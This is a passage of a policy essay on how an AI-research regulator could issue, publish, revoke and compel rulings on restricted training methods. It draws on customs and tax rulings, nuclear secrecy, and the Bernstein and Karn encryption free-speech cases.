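CBP can safely publish an unfavourable ruling, because nobody can misuse the information that importers must pay a higher duty on a tent. But if the division announced a ban on training models by comparing passages of text, every AI developer would learn that the technique was worth trying.

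Rivals can learn something even from a refusal with few details, and they learn more as the office becomes more accurate. Suppose that 5% of the requests an office receives involve real advances that are truly restricted, and that about 30% of its bans are right when it has to rely on forecasts. A rival who knows only that a company has made a request should put the chance of a real advance at 5%. If the office publishes a ban based on forecasts, the rival should raise that to about 30%. A ban after a second review based on measurements would raise it to about 70%.

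The United States deals with this problem in nuclear weapons research through secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making atomic weapons are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out, unless the government decides that publication would be safe. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The National Nuclear Security Administration decides day to day where the boundary lies. Officials sort the information using classification guides, some of which are secret because a detailed list of what to hide would help a weapons designer.

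In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit gave people reason to think the article was close to the truth. An AI office that sued a researcher over a paper could draw attention to the method in the same way. The government later dropped the *Progressive* case as moot, as Scher and colleagues note, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the constitutional protection of speech.

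Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American agencies can also bar private patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions, and they have issued hundreds of such orders on patents related to cryptography. Only the inventor learns that the invention is restricted. For AI research, this means that a secret refusal to one team can't stop a second team from starting the same project in good faith. Several teams might then rediscover a restricted method, increasing the number of people who know it.

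The notes to *Opening Closed Doors* mention two compromises for ethics boards, which are to post examples with the details removed or to publish cases after a delay. Suppose the division banned the method that compares passages of text. It could publish this summary:

The division refused permission for a method that reduces the data needed for training. In a standard test, the method cut the computation needed to train a general language model by more than half.

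Researchers would learn from the summaries how the division applied its limit, but not how the method worked. Some risk would remain, particularly if people already knew that the hospital had applied. The division could therefore release its summaries in batches and leave out the applicant's field. It should release permissions on the same schedule. Otherwise, a rival who knew of an application could take silence to mean a ban.

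Delaying publication is less useful here than for ethics boards. A drug company's trial plans may lose their commercial value within a few years, but a method that halves the computation needed for training would stay dangerous for as long as the cap on computation lasted, and the ban would hold back the better methods that might otherwise make it obsolete. The division could release the details once another team had published the same method, but not simply because five years had passed.

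Researchers still need to know the law, especially if breaking it can lead to prison. Under a fair rule, a secret ruling would bind the applicant who received it and guide the division's own decisions. Other researchers could be punished only under what the division had published, including its limits, its list of permitted methods and its general reasons for refusals. If the division found another team working on a method it had secretly banned, it could order the team to stop, and penalties would apply only to work done after the order.

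Somebody outside the division should also be able to search the secret rulings. Governments could vet one or two members of each large review board to do this. A vetted member who recognised a new project as close to a banned one could refer it to the national office without explaining the match to the team. The team would still guess from the referral that its idea was promising, but other teams would not learn this.

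### When an old permission becomes unsafe

A permission can turn out to be wrong after people have relied on it, and customs law makes such rulings slow to change. If a ruling has been in effect for at least 60 days, CBP must publish its proposed change and allow at least 30 days for comments. After comments close, it has 30 days to publish the final decision, which takes effect 60 days later. With the shortest comment period, the process takes between 90 and 120 days. The procedure also applies when a change would alter how CBP has been treating substantially identical transactions, which protects importers who have no ruling of their own.

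Mondaq's *Importer Saves Millions of Clams in White Sauce Appeal* describes an importer that relied on a 1999 ruling letter. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) later sent the importer a notice that conflicted with the letter. The importer argued that the notice was void because CBP had revoked the ruling without asking for comments, and it won.

People can also dispute which decisions have this protection. An importer of pop-up tents wanted to rely on CBP's approval of a protest, a formal objection to a customs decision. Trade Law Daily's *Protest Decision Wasn't 'Interpretive Determination,' US Says* (2023) reports the government's reply that only interpretive decisions about future transactions have to go through the public procedure. An AI office should specify in advance which of its answers others may rely on, and whether they may also rely on a local review board's approval.

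Ninety days is far too long if a permitted method turns out to be dangerous. Suppose the division has allowed the hospital to compare scans with radiologists' reports, and an engineer elsewhere finds that a small change makes the method work on any text. A public request for comments would reveal the discovery. The hospital should instead have to stop as soon as it is notified, with a chance to argue its case before a vetted reviewer within, say, two weeks. The division could then ask the public to comment on any change to the rule's wording, without mentioning the method.

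Besides protecting the hospital from punishment, the division would have to decide what happens to the work:

- The engineers would stop their experiments and move the code and results to secure storage. They would withdraw any paper that had not yet appeared.
- Doctors could keep using the finished scan reader if nobody could recover the training method from it. Taking it away would hurt patients and do little to protect the secret.
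- If the method was already in print, the division could restrict further work on it, but should not punish people for having read it.
- The government would pay for the lost work, because the team had done what the ruling allowed.

Other hospitals may have relied on the same ruling, so the division would need to find them. Links like those in CROSS would make this much easier. Officials could trace every later ruling that cited the one on radiologists' reports and review those first. The ruling on brain scans could remain in force because it is based on the body's symmetry, which the new finding doesn't affect.

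The division could also keep doubtful permissions from spreading. CBP can change a ruling without public comment during its first 60 days, which gives it a short time to correct mistakes. For AI research, the second review is a better dividing line because officials have measurements of what the method does by that point. Before that review, a permission would protect the team that received it, but no other team could cite it.

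## Whether researchers would ask, and whether they can be required to

Precedents accumulate only if researchers bring their projects to the office, and people with borderline projects often have good reasons to stay away. A government could (1) let researchers classify their own work and punish those who get it wrong, (2) offer voluntary rulings, or (3) forbid certain work until the office permits it.

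### Self-classification with punishment afterwards

Most regulated people already decide for themselves how the law applies to them. Taxpayers work out their own tax, and exporters classify their own goods. The decision is made by the person who knows the project best, and nobody waits for a ruling.

Self-classification relies on the threat of punishment, which is weakest in borderline cases. Givati's *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) shows this for American tax law. Criminal tax evasion requires a voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, so a taxpayer who chooses one of several defensible readings of the law hasn't committed it. The 75% civil fraud penalty also requires intent. A 20% penalty covers negligence and large understatements of tax, but a taxpayer with a defensible position usually avoids it, even if a court would probably reject that position.

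The word "dramatically" in the draft treaty leaves at least as much room for honest disagreement. Recklessness, the standard in the American bill, would be easier to prove than intent, but engineers who had followed a lawyer's advice on the medical exemption could still argue that they had been careful.

Punishment also comes late. A tax authority can collect unpaid tax years afterwards, with interest, but no penalty will recover a published training method.

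### Why taxpayers seldom ask

Few American taxpayers request advance rulings, though scholars and tax advisers have long called them indispensable. In 2007 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued 1,436 rulings, down from 5,782 in 1981, while taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in the courts and 79,479 appeals inside the IRS. Givati concludes that cost explains only part of the difference. The fee had reached $10,000 by 2007, but the IRS issued only 3,920 rulings in 1989, when the fee was no more than about $600.

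He attributes most of the gap to strategy. In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual returns and 1.24% of corporate ones, but it reads every request for a ruling. Applicants must identify themselves. If a taxpayer withdraws a request because officials have hinted at a refusal, the IRS still reports the request to the staff who examine that taxpayer's returns.

The largest companies can expect an audit almost every year, but auditors miss things, and a ruling request points them to the issue the company is least sure about. Requests also go to specialists at the national office, while less expert district staff conduct audits. The taxpayer gains from this difference in expertise because it can appeal if an auditor wrongly rejects the interpretation that lowers its tax, and say nothing if the auditor wrongly accepts it.

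The IRS also has reason to be stricter in a ruling than in an audit. Audit results stay private, but the IRS publishes rulings with the names removed, and lawyers and courts cite them even though the statute bars their use as precedent. One generous ruling can therefore cost the IRS revenue from many taxpayers.

Givati's last reason for not asking is that completing a deal first can strengthen the taxpayer's position. In his example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. A court would choose the higher tax 80% of the time, so the taxpayer expects to pay $68,000 and keep $32,000. Another deal would leave $40,000 after tax. If the taxpayer asks first and the IRS says $80,000, the taxpayer takes the other deal and never goes to court. If the taxpayer has already completed the first deal, the other is no longer available, and going to court for an expected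 $32,000 is better than accepting the higher tax and keeping $20,000. The IRS may then accept the lower tax if it fears losing in court and setting a precedent.

Publication would put an AI office in a similar position. Once project A's team has posted its method online, a refusal would achieve little and a lawsuit would publicize the method, so officials may decide to take no action. A university team is also unlikely to be inspected unless it draws attention to itself. The difference in expertise would matter if applicants could choose between a local review board and the national office.

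Givati finds two advantages in asking the IRS for an advance ruling. It removes the risk of a penalty, though that risk is small. It also lets the taxpayer threaten to drop a deal that would bring the IRS more tax than the alternative. The closest equivalent in AI research is a threat to move the project abroad.

His comparison of rulings with disputes may not hold. Some tax disputes are about what happened, which an advance ruling cannot settle, and one published ruling can save many other taxpayers from having to ask. Taxpayers elsewhere also behave differently. The Jerusalem Post's *How to obtain advance tax rulings* describes seeking rulings before big deals as a long-standing practice in Israel, where the tax authority has begun to publish anonymous summaries.

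Some American taxpayers do ask for advance rulings. Givati reports that in 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on tax-free company spin-offs and transactions by private foundations. A mistake in a spin-off can lead shareholders to sue the managers, and a mistake at a foundation can mean a tax on the manager personally. People seem to ask when the person making the decision would bear the consequences of a mistake. An AI law could encourage requests by making a named research director answerable for each classification.

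*Boon or Bane?* (Diller, Kortebusch and colleagues, 2016) also models the tax authority's incentives. It finds that a revenue-maximising authority will offer rulings if they save enough on audits or raise its chance of detecting doubtful issues. So part of what makes rulings attractive to the authority also makes taxpayers avoid them. The paper also finds that rulings can encourage investment and benefit both sides under some conditions. These results are theoretical, and Diller and colleagues suggest using future rule changes to test them.

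Publicity can also deter applicants. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors have been shying away from rulings as disclosure rules expand. Delay has the same effect in export control. Officials at two companies told GAO in 2002 that slow answers had made them reluctant to ask the State Department again, and GAO noted that such companies may decide for themselves which agency has jurisdiction.

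### What asking is worth

Diller and Vollert, in *Economic analysis of advance tax rulings*, use decision theory to work out the highest fee an investor would pay for a ruling. A research team could do a similar calculation. Take a project worth 100 to its team, in any unit, with a 10% chance of being restricted. If the team goes ahead without asking and the project is restricted, there is a 30% chance that the authorities find out and impose a penalty of 1,000. Going ahead is worth

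100 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000) = 70.

If the team asks and the office refuses only restricted projects, the team keeps its project 90% of the time. If the delay costs 15, asking is worth

(0.9 × 100) − 15 = 75.

The team should ask if the office makes no mistakes. But if the office also refuses some harmless projects by mistake, bringing its refusals to 20% of requests like this one, asking is worth only 65 and the team should go ahead without asking. A team would accept a loss from delay of up to 20 if the office makes no mistakes, but only up to 10 if it makes these.

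In general, a team gains by asking if

*pdF* > *rV* + *c*

where *p* is the chance that the project is restricted, *d* the chance of detection, *F* the penalty, *r* the chance of refusal, *V* the value of the project and *c* the cost of delay. The table changes one number at a time.

| Situation | Going ahead | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70 | 75 |
| Office refuses 20% of requests | 70 | 65 |
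| Delay costs 25 | 70 | 65 |
| Chance of detection is 5%, as it might be at a small university | 95 | 75 |
| Chance of detection is 90%, as it might be at a company with resident inspectors | 10 | 75 |
| Courts excuse half of those caught because the rule was vague | 85 | 75 |

Whether researchers would ask for a ruling depends most on how likely violations are to be detected. Companies with inspectors on site would probably use a voluntary office, but universities mostly would not, however fast and accurate its rulings were.

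The formula also shows which projects teams would bring to the office. With the original numbers and an office that makes no mistakes, asking for a ruling is the better choice if the chance of restriction is above 7.5%. If the chance is above a third, a team that couldn't get a ruling would do best to drop the project. At 40%, for example, going ahead is worth −20, while asking is worth 45. Voluntary rulings therefore allow some harmless projects to go ahead that teams would otherwise have dropped for fear of punishment.

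Advance rulings and review boards do much less to catch restricted work among the projects that look safest. Twenty teams might each see a 5% chance that their work is restricted, and each would reasonably go ahead without asking. On average, one of the twenty projects would be restricted. Teams that already know their work is restricted have no reason to ask.

A government could encourage researchers to ask for a ruling without requiring it. It could let a lawyer describe a project without naming the team, and forbid the office to pass requests to investigators unless the team lied. It could also treat failing to ask about an obviously doubtful project as evidence of recklessness, which would raise the expected penalty for the people who ought to ask.

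### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

American cryptographers have worked under a gentler arrangement. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publishing them. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which is harder when foreigners use good encryption. Under the voluntary review that followed, the agency could ask an author to change a paper or hold it back, but the author could refuse.

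An author who can ignore the reviewers' answer loses only a little time by asking, so *r* in the formula is zero. But a non-binding review stops only authors who agree to stop. It might work among academics who share the reviewers' worries about more capable AI. It would do little about a company that expected to profit from the method and could use it without publishing.

### Compulsory permission

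A compulsory system reaches the teams that would never volunteer. Because everyone in a category has to apply, an application is no longer a sign that something may be wrong. The office also sees the small gains that no team would think worth reporting.

Penalties can also be lower if they are for failing to apply rather than for doing restricted research. With the 20% refusal rate, a team asks only if it expects to lose more than 35 by keeping quiet. A penalty for doing restricted research applies to only one project in ten, so with a 30% chance of detection it has to exceed about 1,170. A penalty for failing to apply covers every hidden project, harmless or not, so with the same chance of detection it would only have to exceed about 117. Investigators would probably notice harmless projects less often, which would raise that figure, but a university could pay several times 117 more easily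 than 1,170.

Failure to apply is also easier to prove than a misreading of "dramatically", if the law states clearly who must apply. A duty to submit "borderline" projects would be ambiguous too. The law could instead rely on facts that anyone can check, such as whether an experiment trains a general language model above a certain size. Project C's benchmark would need a separate rule, since writing test problems requires no training.

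American law makes it much harder to require researchers to ask for a ruling before publishing than before running an experiment, as two cryptographers learned after asking the State Department for jurisdiction determinations.

### Bernstein's program and Karn's disk

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. American export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system from a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The program he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

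In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the department replied that he needed one for his program, his academic paper and instructions he had written in English. He sued after an unproductive exchange of letters. The department did not explain until June 1995 that its rules did not restrict the paper.

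Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1996. That December President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 Patel found its rules unconstitutional too. She suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The appeal panel upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. In September the court agreed to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) records. The government relaxed its encryption rules soon afterwards, and the larger panel never decided the question. The first panel's reasoning is therefore no longer binding. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still treats the 1997 ruling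 as the leading case on encryption and free speech.

In February 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department to rule on whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that it did not. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. His two appeals within the department took 119 and 190 days, and both failed.

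He also lost in court. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's ruling on the disk. Karn could still argue that the control violated the Constitution, but the judge rejected that argument. The judge reasoned that it was rational to treat the disk and the book differently because Karn conceded that encrypting something with the printed code took more time and effort.

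An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because control had passed to Commerce, which classified the disk again. James A. Lewis, a Commerce director, wrote to Karn that the department's rules fully satisfied the Constitution.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the American Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Against compulsory permission, the argument runs as follows:

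1. A paper or program that explains a training method is speech.
2. A rule that forbids people to publish it until an official agrees is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.
3. The government can overcome that presumption only by proving that publication would do grave and immediate harm, or by binding its officials to clear standards and strict procedures.
4. A compulsory ruling on AI research would do neither.

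Papers are plainly speech, so the dispute over the first premise is about code. The Ninth Circuit panel found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the form that computers run. The judge in Karn's case assumed that the disk contained speech and ruled against him on other grounds.

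The panel relied on two established reasons for distrusting prior restraints. People who need an official's approval censor themselves, and an official with wide discretion can hide abuses of it. Some companies that sold encryption products had told the National Research Council, for a study, that they had reason to suppress their complaints because the same officials would decide their next applications.

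The clearest statement of the procedures is in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. As the panel summarised it, any restraint before a court rules must last only a short, specified time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor must also start the lawsuit and prove its case. Supreme Court justices have since disagreed about whether the censor always has to start the lawsuit.

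The export rules failed to guarantee either a timely decision or court review. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. The department had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel considered hardly any limit.

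The draft treaty falls short of these standards because it sets no deadline, gives researchers no appeal and uses undefined terms. Its drafters could correct all of that, so the fourth premise is the easiest to defeat.

The exception for grave and immediate harm would help a government less. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper that makes training a third cheaper could do damage only after somebody read it, adapted the method, obtained the chips and trained a model. A government could argue that the harm is irreparable from the day the paper appears, and the argument gets stronger as the saving grows, but Stewart's test also requires the damage to be immediate.

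### The government's reply

In both cases the government answered that it was regulating what a program does, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Source code can make a computer encrypt messages, which a recipe or blueprint cannot do. The NSA recommended controlling encryption software solely on that basis.

The judge in Karn's case accepted a version of this. Because the government wanted to keep encryption away from foreign intelligence targets and had no objection to Karn's ideas, the judge applied the more lenient test that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 for a man who burned his draft card. That test requires a control to serve an important interest within the government's power and restrict speech no more than necessary. Karn pointed out that people abroad could already get the same code, but the judge refused to weigh that, calling it a foreign-policy question for the President.

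The Ninth Circuit panel rejected the argument because a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and because people write it partly for other people to read. The panel also warned that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that ordinary speech shouldn't lose its protection when they did. The dissenting judge thought that exchanging code was conduct, and that it wasn't expressive often enough for Bernstein to challenge the whole licensing system.

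The panel's warning matters more now that programs can write working code from a plain-English description. If text loses protection because a machine can use it, hardly any paper on training methods is protected. Otherwise, the government has to justify controls on code in the same way as controls on papers.

In AI research, the reply works best for experiments. The panel gave building permits as an example of a general law that isn't censorship, even though a city could misuse the permit requirement against a newspaper that wanted to build a printing plant. Requiring permission to train a model above a certain size is closer to requiring a building permit than to requiring a film board's approval.

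| What needs permission in project A | Closest comparison | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Running the pruning experiments | Building permit | Weak |
| Publishing the code | Bernstein's program, Karn's disk | Courts have disagreed |
| Publishing the paper | Bernstein's paper, Karn's book | Strong |

Scientists could reply that the freedom to publish results is worth little without the freedom to obtain them. Neither case tested that argument, because nobody had tried to stop Bernstein or Karn from doing the research.

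### A duty that could survive in court

An American law could therefore require permission for experiments and treat publication separately. A team would submit its paper, and the office would have, say, thirty days to clear it or ask a judge to block publication. The judge would hear the case in private to keep the method secret, and the office would have to prove that the method crossed a published limit, such as halving the computation needed for a standard test. A judge can check a measurement much more easily than a claim that a method "materially" advances AI.

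Holding back project A's paper after a missed deadline makes sense as a precaution, but under *Freedman* a late office can't hold a paper indefinitely. It would have to go to court in time or let the team publish. The law also could not copy the arms-export statute's ban on court review.

Attaching conditions to federal funding avoids some of these difficulties. Scientists who take this money for pathogen research already accept reviews that the government might struggle to impose on everyone. Such conditions would not reach companies that pay for their own AI research. Conferences and journals could also refuse papers that lack a ruling, since most are private and the First Amendment restrains only the government. But officials who pressured them to do so would invite a First Amendment lawsuit.

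### Outside the United States

The objection is weaker in most other countries. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society, including for national security. The European Court of Human Rights has said that prior restraints require the most careful scrutiny, but it doesn't presume them unlawful. Germany's constitution forbids censorship and protects research, but the country's export office requires permits for some scientific publications. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution's guarantees of speech and research.

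A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacle in the United States, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. The draft's ban on publishing would therefore be hardest to enforce in one of the two countries it most depends on. If an American judge allowed a team to publish a method that China had suppressed at home, the United States would have broken the treaty without any official deciding to. The drafters could prepare for this by requiring governments to warn their partners as soon as they ask a court to stop a paper, and by agreeing in advance how the treaty's limits would change if the court refused.
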